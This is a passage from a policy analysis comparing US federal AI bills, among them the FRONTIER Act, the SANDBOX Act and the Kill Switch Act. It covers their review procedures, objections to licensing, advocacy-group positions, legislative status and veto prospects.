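This route takes almost seven months, compared with two weeks for the partial withdrawal, and it gives the White House the final decision. A rival might be able to challenge the result, and the law firm Steptoe expects competitors as well as applicants to litigate over approvals. But the bill's list of decisions that courts can review includes the agency's record and not the White House office's ruling on appeal. If Commerce never answered, there would be no agency record to challenge, so a rival would have to argue that the APA lets courts review the White House office's decision anyway.

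### Objections to licensing by statute

One fear is that regulation protects the largest labs, because reports, auditors and lawyers cost a start-up nearly as much as a large company. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, responds that it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). The verification requirement is limited to those companies, but any company that trains a model above the computing threshold would have to publish reports, whatever its revenue.

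Commerce could also use the thresholds to favor particular companies. The bill lets it raise them but not lower them, and only through a rule with public comment. If three hypothetical labs had spent $60 billion, $40 billion and $12 billion on AI, raising the spending threshold from $10 billion to $15 billion would exempt only the third from verification, without naming it. Congress could at least review that rule.

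Critics also worry that a licensing agency, which the Cato Institute opposes, would make approval political. The objection is strongest against the Sanders–Casar bill, because a cabinet secretary whom the president can fire would head the department that approves every advanced system. The FRONTIER Act does not require government approval for release, but it lets the Commerce Department choose which verification organizations to license. These organizations must prove their independence from the AI industry but not from the administration, so a commerce secretary could license a lenient one for a favored lab to hire.

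Delay is a smaller problem for bills that restrict models only after a danger is found. But the Sanders–Casar pause would last until a department that does not yet exist finishes its rules, which could take years.

Much of this debate depends on whether officials already have the power to stop a release. If they do not, a statute adds a burden. If they do, as events in June 2026 strongly suggest, a statute can reduce their discretion by fixing the grounds, the deadlines and the route to court. That is a reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act's emergency section to the present arrangement, even for someone who dislikes regulation. The argument is weaker for the Kill Switch Act, which adds a new power and leaves the old ones in place.

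Safety groups object that weak bills would leave too much to companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Public Citizen and other groups asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would require the audits. It only partly meets the demand for government standards, because Commerce would write minimum requirements while each developer chose its own risk thresholds. It does not meet the demand on state laws, since it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in disclosure, auditing and incident reporting.

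The Center for American Progress is more concerned with officials' discretion. A bill that only made labs publish more would not change the government's secret standards or unpublished partner lists. The SANDBOX Act would give officials more discretion. The Revolving Door Project, a group that criticizes corporate influence in government, argues that the act's procedures favor the companies seeking waivers. The act would presume that an agency consents if it does not respond, which supports that view.

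### Status and the president's veto

None of the five proposals has become law. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

| Proposal | Latest step | Main obstacle from January |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Referred to two House committees on July 23, 2026 | 60 votes in the Senate, then a possible veto |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Sponsors must introduce it |
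| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 | Democrats' willingness to give Trump's officials more power |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | An almost certain veto |
| SANDBOX Act | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 | Democratic control of committees |

The FRONTIER Act has the broadest support of these bills. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Section 8(l) gives Trump a reason to veto the bill because it would limit the president's powers, though the bill's override of state laws may give the White House a reason to accept it.

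Cappelletti reports that Trump has resisted recent calls for more oversight of AI. Since Democrats will still lack the votes in January to override a veto, their best chance is to attach a narrow measure to a bill the president needs, as supporters of the chip restrictions are doing with the annual defense bill. Section 8(l) is short enough to be attached this way.

The veto matters less for bills that give officials new powers. Trump could sign the Kill Switch Act and let the homeland security secretary use its shutdown power, or sign the SANDBOX Act and let the White House grant waivers. The SANDBOX program would end after 12 years, but the shutdown power would have no expiry date.
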